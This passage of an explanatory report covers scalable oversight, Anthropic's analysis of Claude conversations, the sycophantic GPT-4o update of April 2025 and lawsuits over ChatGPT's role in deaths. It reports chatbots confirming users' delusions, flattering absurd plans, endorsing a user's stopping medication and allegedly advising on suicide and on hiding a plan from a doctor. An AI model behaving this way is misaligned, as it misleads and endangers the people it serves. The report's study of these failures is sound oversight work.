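Jain and colleagues tested several of these ideas on the sentences from Gemini. They built an AI checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. When its confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced its verdict with the majority vote of human raters.

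| Who decides | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

People decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, their majority votes were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Combining the two worked because they made different mistakes and the checker's confidence was a good guide to when it would be wrong. If a checker were confident in its wrong answers, those sentences would not be sent to people.

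The checker's evidence helped raters more reliably than its reasoning and verdict did. When raters saw the reasoning and verdict, they did much better on sentences the checker had judged correctly but significantly worse on those it had got wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. When they saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the checker was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Apparently they could use the evidence without adopting the checker's conclusion.

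Practice may explain part of the last increase in the table, from 89.3% to 91.3%, because raters from the same pool had done more fact-checking by then. In a comparison that ran both conditions at the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy on the hard sentences by only four points, from 69.3% to 73.3%. After raters had even more practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the fuller kinds of assistance made them less accurate. The combination of AI and unaided people then reached 90.3%. A developer would have to keep testing whether its tools still help the people using them.

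Critiques written by AI systems have a similar weakness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Criticisms by the top-rated human reviewers were correct 92.3% of the time, and those by three AI models were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But the models' correct criticisms concerned more important problems. A judge who reads such critiques learns of serious faults they might have missed, but must also reject more false alarms. A critique can also influence its readers too much. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only weak evidence, because the trial had just four readers.

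Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges, has had mixed results. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Jain and colleagues showed raters one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. Raters did no better than without help, whether or not the sentence was accurate, and may have ignored the arguments. The debate had only one round, so neither side could reply. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier studies debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge couldn't read.

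In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple aids in a more realistic setting, where people know the model is usually right. They gave 192 people questions that were hard without specialist knowledge and that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. All participants could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall accuracy. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's longer answers online, some with a research plan the model had written. With or without the plan, participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

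Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from people answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer for the rest. That strategy stops working when the model knows everything the person does. They cite a review of 106 experiments that found a similar pattern. People working with AI gained when people had been the better judges to begin with, and usually lost when the AI had been.

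Few of these tests used AI systems that had learned to mislead. Wen and colleagues did try one form of automated help on such a system, a model trained with RLHF. They used a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model.

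The successes so far involve facts that people can look up. Jain and colleagues expect people to stay necessary even if AI systems become better fact-checkers, partly because people are by definition the authority on what they want. But the users a chatbot had talked out of apologising were also reporting what they wanted, and a search engine would have found no error in the chatbot's reply. A better check would be to ask someone outside the conversation who cannot rate the reply, such as the friend they had quarrelled with.

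## Records of real conversations

Researchers who study a chatbot's logs are also outside the conversation and can't rate its replies. If a user describes a quarrel with a friend, they know the friend only from what the user wrote. But they can see what people ask, what the chatbot answers and which answers people approve of. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study of sycophancy.

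### Three kinds of harm

They looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell them that the land is degraded scrub. It might press them to rank jobs above wildlife when that isn't their own ranking. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their view, and they submit it because they are short of time. Losing a skill or taking advice from an authority doesn't count as harm in itself.

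A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written.

AI models did the grading, partly to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded these. To check the grades, a person labelled 50 other conversations for the three harms and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same grade as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every label except "severe".

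The table shows how often the harms occurred. The severe rates for value judgments and actions come from The Decoder, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Harm | What counts as severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that the harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
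| Borrowed value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against one's values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Even a few false alarms can inflate rates this low. If Opus wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce about two thirds of the rate for false beliefs, and a check on 50 conversations couldn't detect it. In a separate test, the first screening step made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

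The differences between topics are large enough to be more reliable. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one harm, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. An average over all of a chatbot's traffic is therefore a poor guide to the potential for harm when people ask for advice about their relationships.

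In most of the conversations with potential for false beliefs, Claude confirmed a suspicion the user already had rather than making something up, and the user then built on the confirmation. Some users came to see technical glitches and chance meetings as proof of a conspiracy against them, while Claude's replies included words such as "CONFIRMED". In conversations about value judgments, Claude often called the user's partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing only one side. In conversations about actions, it typically wrote complete messages to lovers and relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged. Some users later came back and said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

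### What users approved of

Claude.ai has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones. Sharma and colleagues graded 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the sample. For each of the three harms, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for that harm.

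Approval fell once users recognised that something had gone wrong. Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values often included expressions of regret, and they had far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief had more thumbs-ups than average. Like Bob in the theory of changing values, someone who thinks the chatbot has helped him uncover a plot has no reason to complain about the chatbot.

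The finding has some weaknesses. A rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may reward kindness or practical help that came alongside the bad advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Timing may also explain part of the gap. Overall approval rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and the share of conversations with potential for harm rose over the same period. A disproportionate share of these conversations therefore came from months when ratings were higher overall, which alone could put their approval up to four percentage points above the average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but they don't report a similar check by month.

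Even with these doubts, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use ratings as a safeguard. If users had noticed and disliked these conversations, approval should have been clearly below average, but it wasn't.

### Whether a reward model discourages such answers

Developers rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit one of the three harms from a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and Opus judged whether each answer supported the harm. The researchers then applied best-of-$N$ sampling with the reward model.

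The share of harmful answers did not change substantially as $N$ grew. In terms of Shapira and colleagues' theorem, harmful answers had almost no correlation with high rewards. The reward model was thus less favourable to such answers than users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them. A model that already gave harmful answers when training began would probably continue to do so.

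The examples make the result look less alarming. In one, a tired user with a report due at five has eaten nothing by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop, eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but ends by asking what sounds doable. Opus classed the first as harmful, while the reward model scored it 0.838 and the second −0.139. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would choose the first answer 73% of the time, and many people would agree with that choice. Sharma and colleagues admit that the grading was noisy, and that answers with identical advice were sometimes graded differently depending on whether they included a phrase such as "you know best".

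They suggest training reward models on how people fare in the long term, and having chatbots check in with users from time to time. They also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. If so, a developer who trained the chatbot to hand every decision back to users would be overruling them.

### Why the rate rose in 2025

Potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations over the 14 months, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the new models. The increase took several months, and a change caused only by a release should have appeared at once.

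A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Signs of vulnerability increased too. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating it. Better models could even have produced the trend by making fewer mistakes. If programmers have less reason to press thumbs-down on broken code, conversations about divorce and illness make up a larger share of those that users rate. The researchers think several of these causes probably contributed.

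They also found that subjects such as mental health took up a larger share of rated conversations in months when their rate of potential harm was higher, with a correlation of 0.92. Users may be drawn to such conversations, but any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated, and the researchers acknowledge other possible causes.

### Who presses the buttons

All of these ratings come from people who chose to give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated only 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. So few ratings can mislead if pleased and displeased users respond at different rates. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are pleased and 3% of them press thumbs-up, while 400 are displeased and 1% of them press thumbs-down. The developer receives 18 thumbs-ups and 4 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 82%, although only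 60% of users are pleased.

Serious complaints may be the least likely to come through the thumbs buttons. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes tests in which participants readily used the buttons for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When an answer seemed potentially harmful, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded a vote.

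Typed feedback gives a different impression. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that users' later messages often contained negative feedback and rarely contained praise. A satisfied user can ask the next question, while a dissatisfied one has to explain what was wrong to get a better answer. The two kinds of feedback come from different products and users, so they can't be compared exactly. But a developer might conclude that users were mostly happy or mostly annoyed, depending on which kind they trained on.

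### People and AI learning from each other

Anthropic's logs show what happened within single conversations. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that when an AI system learns over many rounds from people who have been learning from it, the exchange can make a whole population confident of something false. They call this lock-in.

Their mathematical model has $N-1$ users and one AI system, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Every user receives a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at each step. Users report their current estimates and how confident they are, the AI system combines the reports, and everyone sees the result. Each user then treats that result as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier report. As a result, they count the same evidence twice, report their increased confidence, and later count it again.

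Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI system gives each user's report, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives the AI system's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own evidence. Each round trip multiplies existing confidence by

$$k = (N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth if $k$ is at most 1, and nobody's does otherwise. At $k = 1.1$, for example, 50 round trips multiply early confidence by about 117, and 100 multiply it by nearly 14,000. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh that confidence, and errors in the first few measurements become permanent. The result holds without optimisation pressure, unlike the earlier example in which a 70% majority kept growing.

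With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough to pass the threshold. If the AI system gives each person the same weight however many there are, lock-in looks almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users. If it instead averaged the reports, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and $k$ would equal $\lambda_2$, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI system more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each person's view less weight in a larger group. They also list forces that their model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

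They next simulated the process in words, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views, following instructions about how far to trust the authority. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, opinions began divided around the middle, and after 200 rounds almost all were at about 0.9.

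This shows that the loop can run in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the agents to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that might have changed their minds. All 100 agents were copies of one model, so they may have converged on that model's leanings. If they had simply averaged their divided views, they would have ended near the middle.

### Looking for lock-in in WildChat

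For real evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT on another website. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, arranged the concepts in a tree of broader and narrower groups, and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were:

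$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest group that contains two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$. $D$ is 1 when the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical.

If people and chatbots were narrowing each other's ideas, the variety of concepts should fall over time. It did among users of GPT-4. Among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, variety rose for moral, political and religious concepts but fell across concepts as a whole.

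The second test looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The researchers reasoned that most influences on what people write change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of these dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. Other measures broadly agreed for two of the switches. For the third, only two of the six versions of the test showed a statistically significant fall, and one showed a rise.

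New versions might also have attracted different users, so the researchers followed the most active 1% individually. Variety fell on all six measures after updates, but the fall was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 people, a fall that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

### Other explanations for the drop

The lock-in account requires a new version to have absorbed users' opinions and passed them back. The study observed neither step. A new version also differs from the old one in other ways, such as what it refuses and which tasks it does well. If an update made the model better at a few popular tasks, people would use it more for those, and variety would fall even if the model had not absorbed users' opinions and passed them back.

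Events outside the chatbot could also change the trend. The end of a school term changes who is online, and an election or a war can lead people to focus their political questions on one subject. Qiu and colleagues argue that users leaving for rival chatbots is an unlikely cause, because the rivals' releases didn't coincide with the switches. They suggest that people may have moved some specialised tasks from one GPT model to the other, though this wouldn't explain why the two differed on moral and political concepts. They concede that anything else that changed at about the same time could have distorted their results, and that they don't know why the drops occurred.

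A more basic problem is that their method records the subjects people raise but largely leaves out the positions they take. A user who wants stricter gun laws and one who wants none would both contribute the concept "gun control". Variety could fall because everyone was asking about the same election, even if they disagreed about it, or stay high while everyone came to agree. To detect lock-in of values, researchers would need to track opinions, as Qiu and colleagues did in their simulations.

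The WildChat results are therefore compatible with a feedback loop but don't establish one. The researchers call them early-stage evidence and recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run.

### What the logs leave out

Someone who sends a break-up message written by a chatbot may regret it six months later, but is unlikely to reopen the old conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation in isolation, so they could count regret only if the user expressed it there. They therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound.

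Surveys can supply some of what conversation records lack. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users with how they used Claude. Wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. But people who are doing well may approach AI differently as a result, so the link doesn't show which came first.

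Few outsiders can check such findings. Anthropic acknowledges that independent researchers must choose between companies' own analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, and public collections, which overrepresent casual use. In spring 2026, it let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude's usage data, a trial it hopes to expand.

Wider access still wouldn't reveal what the same people would have believed without the chatbot. A man whose suspicions Claude confirmed might have found the same encouragement on a web forum, or his sister might have talked him out of them. A company could learn more by giving a new version to a random half of its users and asking both halves about their opinions months later. That would measure the difference between the two versions, but measuring the effect of having chatbots would require a comparison group that AI hasn't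 influenced. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, question whether such a group still exists.

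## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI already gives new versions of ChatGPT to a small group of users before releasing them to everyone, though it looks at ratings and usage rather than people's opinions months later. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in such a trial, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025.

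### How the update weakened a safeguard

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small changes to training separately and then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards based on whether its answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight OpenAI gives each reward affects how the finished model behaves.

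The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, newer data, and memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user from earlier conversations). One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible signal to want, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

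A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the original rewards score a correction one point higher than an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, and each of three changes shifts the gap 0.4 points towards agreement. The starting model agrees 20% of the time, and training uses $\beta = 3$.

| Changes included | Correction's lead in score | Share of agreeing answers after training |
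|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| One | 0.6 | 4% |
| Two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 31% |

A team that tested each change separately would see agreement in 4% of answers and might dismiss it. With all three changes together, agreement scores higher than correction, so training makes it more common.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

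### The checks before launch

Staff tested the combined model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good, including on behaviour. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress rather than to stop a launch.

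None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the company's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

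OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' doubts alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from trial users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision was probably harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers hadn't identified a specific fault, and OpenAI doesn't report how often similar doubts before other launches had proved unfounded.

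However, the trial was less independent of the training than it seemed. One of the measures OpenAI uses in such trials is the share of thumbs-up ratings, and it had trained the updated model to earn them. If the model had learned to do so by flattery, the flattery would have helped it do well in the trial. Casper and colleagues had warned that training and evaluation could share a failure in this way.

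### Four days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples in which ChatGPT praised an absurd business plan and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

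By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and they finished about 24 hours later.

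OpenAI was able to correct the fault within days because it could go back to an older model that it considered more balanced, instead of collecting better comparisons and training again. A developer that discovers a fault after several further updates, or finds the same fault in every earlier version, doesn't have that option.

### Why users liked the answers and disliked the model

Trial users and the people who complained came from the same population, but they were judging different things. Suppose someone shows a chatbot ten business ideas, only one of which is good. The old version praises the good idea and criticises the rest, while the new version praises all ten. If the user enjoys praise and rates each answer separately, the new version wins nine times and draws once. If they look back over all ten answers, they can see that the new version's praise is worthless because it would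 have praised anything.

When users posted ChatGPT's answers online, people could make this kind of judgment without having all ten conversations themselves. Someone whose plan ChatGPT had called brilliant could see it praise a ridiculous one. Readers were also not the ones being flattered, so they could judge the reply to the user who had stopped taking medication more coolly than that user could.

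A full release also produces rare failures that a small trial is likely to miss. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly enough for someone to publicise it, a trial of 5,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of including no such failures, while a release with a hundred million conversations would produce about 10,000 of them.

So users' approval helped the fault get past testing, and their complaints exposed it within days. But the complaints don't show what most users thought. A few thousand people can complain loudly about a product with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how many disliked the update. Most users may have liked it until OpenAI withdrew it. The fault was also unusually easy to see. Users would have less to complain about if a model agreed slightly too often, or only with certain people, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

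### What OpenAI promised, and what its account leaves open

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when trial users are pleased. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions early and give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

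The new sycophancy tests address a fault OpenAI now knows about. OpenAI's promise to take testers' unease seriously matters more for faults nobody has thought of, since a tester can notice that something is wrong before anyone can say what it is. Some critics wanted the company to let testers stop a launch until someone could explain their doubts.

OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. A former OpenAI researcher argued that any training on them is risky because nobody understands all the ways they can go wrong. The case for keeping them is that they reveal many ordinary failures, such as broken code or a misunderstood question. A developer could keep that benefit by using the ratings to find bad answers for staff to examine, without rewarding the model for pleasing users.

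OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy the thumbs ratings caused. That would require training the same update with and without the thumbs reward and comparing the results, and the company reports no such experiment. It also doesn't report the weight of the new reward, the number of trial users or how much sycophancy rose. OpenAI's explanation is plausible because it fits Shapira and colleagues' theorem and the thumbs data from Anthropic, but neither involved a test of this model.

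The most credible parts of OpenAI's account are those that embarrass the company, such as the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers' doubts. It had little to gain by inventing them. The promised reforms are harder to assess, because outsiders can't see whether the company has since blocked a launch over similar doubts or released another model despite them.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

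In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some missed the older model's warmth, and others had built their work around the model. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, the company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would permanently retire the model, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

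These protests make the lesson of April less clear. Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back had used it for months and were judging its conduct over many conversations, rather than rating one flattering answer. Yet they were defending a model that others criticised as too agreeable. Public pressure, which had helped to remove one version of GPT-4o in April, helped to bring another back in August.

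The protesters weren't necessarily mistaken. They were not asking for the withdrawn April update, and someone can reasonably prefer a warm writing partner to a cooler one. But people whom the model served well and people who had come to depend on it in ways that harmed them would both sincerely ask for it back, so we can't tell the two groups apart by their protests. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob raises the same difficulty.

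### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the later lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had used GPT-4o. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

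OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its response to the suit, OpenAI blames his misuse of the product and cites terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that the complaint quotes selectively from his conversations. The logs cited in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't fully check that claim.

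Adam died on 11 April 2025, nearly two weeks before OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. If his parents' allegations are true, earlier versions of GPT-4o had a serious fault that neither ratings nor public complaint exposed in time. Adam's conversations were private, and his parents discovered them only after he died. The public could correct the April update quickly because so many people saw its behaviour and shared it.

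Lawyers for other plaintiffs, in a petition to have eight lawsuits managed together, alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence, partly through "heightened sycophancy". Some plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week so that it could launch the original GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini in May 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI's problems with launch decisions began well before the April 2025 update.

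An October 2026 lawsuit challenges the priorities in OpenAI's behaviour specification. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o wrote her a 25-day plan to stop taking her seizure medication and advised her to hide the plan from her doctor. She died in February 2026, about a day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents' lawyers point out that the Model Spec bars users from overriding its limits on reproducing copyrighted text but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. They argue that medication advice needed an equally firm limit.

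The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the complaint also cites a low level of the drug in her blood. IBTimes UK notes that neither finding establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible. An OpenAI spokesperson called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT should not replace professional medical care. He said newer models were better at recognising urgent situations.

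The courts' decisions so far have been procedural. The Superior Court of California's *Order re* (3 February 2026) grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases for joint management. OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge found the cases complex and suitable for coordination, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Lanier Law Firm, which represents plaintiffs in the coordinated lawsuits, later counted 19 of them in *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

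Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a related case over two deaths because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all its claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, citing the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

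Lawsuits could fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's account, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in San Francisco were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

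## Surveys and assemblies that ask the public how AI should behave

The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death asks a court to judge, after the event, priorities that OpenAI set for its model. Developers have also tried asking the public about such priorities in advance. In principle, this avoids a weakness of ratings, because people can judge a rule before any chatbot has flattered them. It also raises questions about whom to ask, what to ask them, and who decides what to do with the answers.

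### From public statements to a trained model

The fullest attempt to train a model on rules from the public is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues report that they recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. They matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because they depended on the company's tools for tracking participants. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

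Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with because participants in pilots without examples had often been confused. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that written principles couldn't fulfill, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

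A simple count of votes would have let a large group outvote a small one. The researchers instead used software to sort participants into groups with similar voting records. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then gave each statement $s$ a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score estimates the chance that a random member of each group $g$ agrees with the statement, then multiplies those chances. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a rule. About 77% of all participants then support it, but it scores only 0.38. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74.

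Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic was already using for Claude. The lowest score included was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in each group. They chose this cut-off only because they wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and thought their training method was more likely to work on a text of familiar length.

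The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and random seeds. The public had replaced the developer as the author of the first model's principles, but both models still learned helpfulness from the same paid raters' comparisons.

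### What the public's principles changed

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version had more about objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More than half its principles described behaviour to encourage, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on behaviour to avoid.

The two models performed almost identically on tests of ability. The scores in the last two rows of the table come from 500 comparisons by raters for each pair of models, on a scale where Anthropic's existing Claude Instant 1.2 scores 0.

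| Measure | Model trained on the public's constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on many academic subjects, correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems, correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. It favoured Anthropic's constitution, though the paper's table labels the score "harmfulness". A gap of 22 points on this scale means that raters would choose one model's answer over the other's about 53% of the time.

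The clearest benefit was on a test of social stereotypes, where the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories. Disability had one of the larger reductions, which is consistent with the public's principles on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they don't know how much these scores would vary if they repeated the training.

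When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly trained model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the publicly trained model declined more often to give political opinions, so its answers to a set of opinion polls matched those of Americans 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model's did, among both conservatives and liberals. The weaker match isn't necessarily a failure, since people who ask for an impartial chatbot aren't asking for one that shares their politics.

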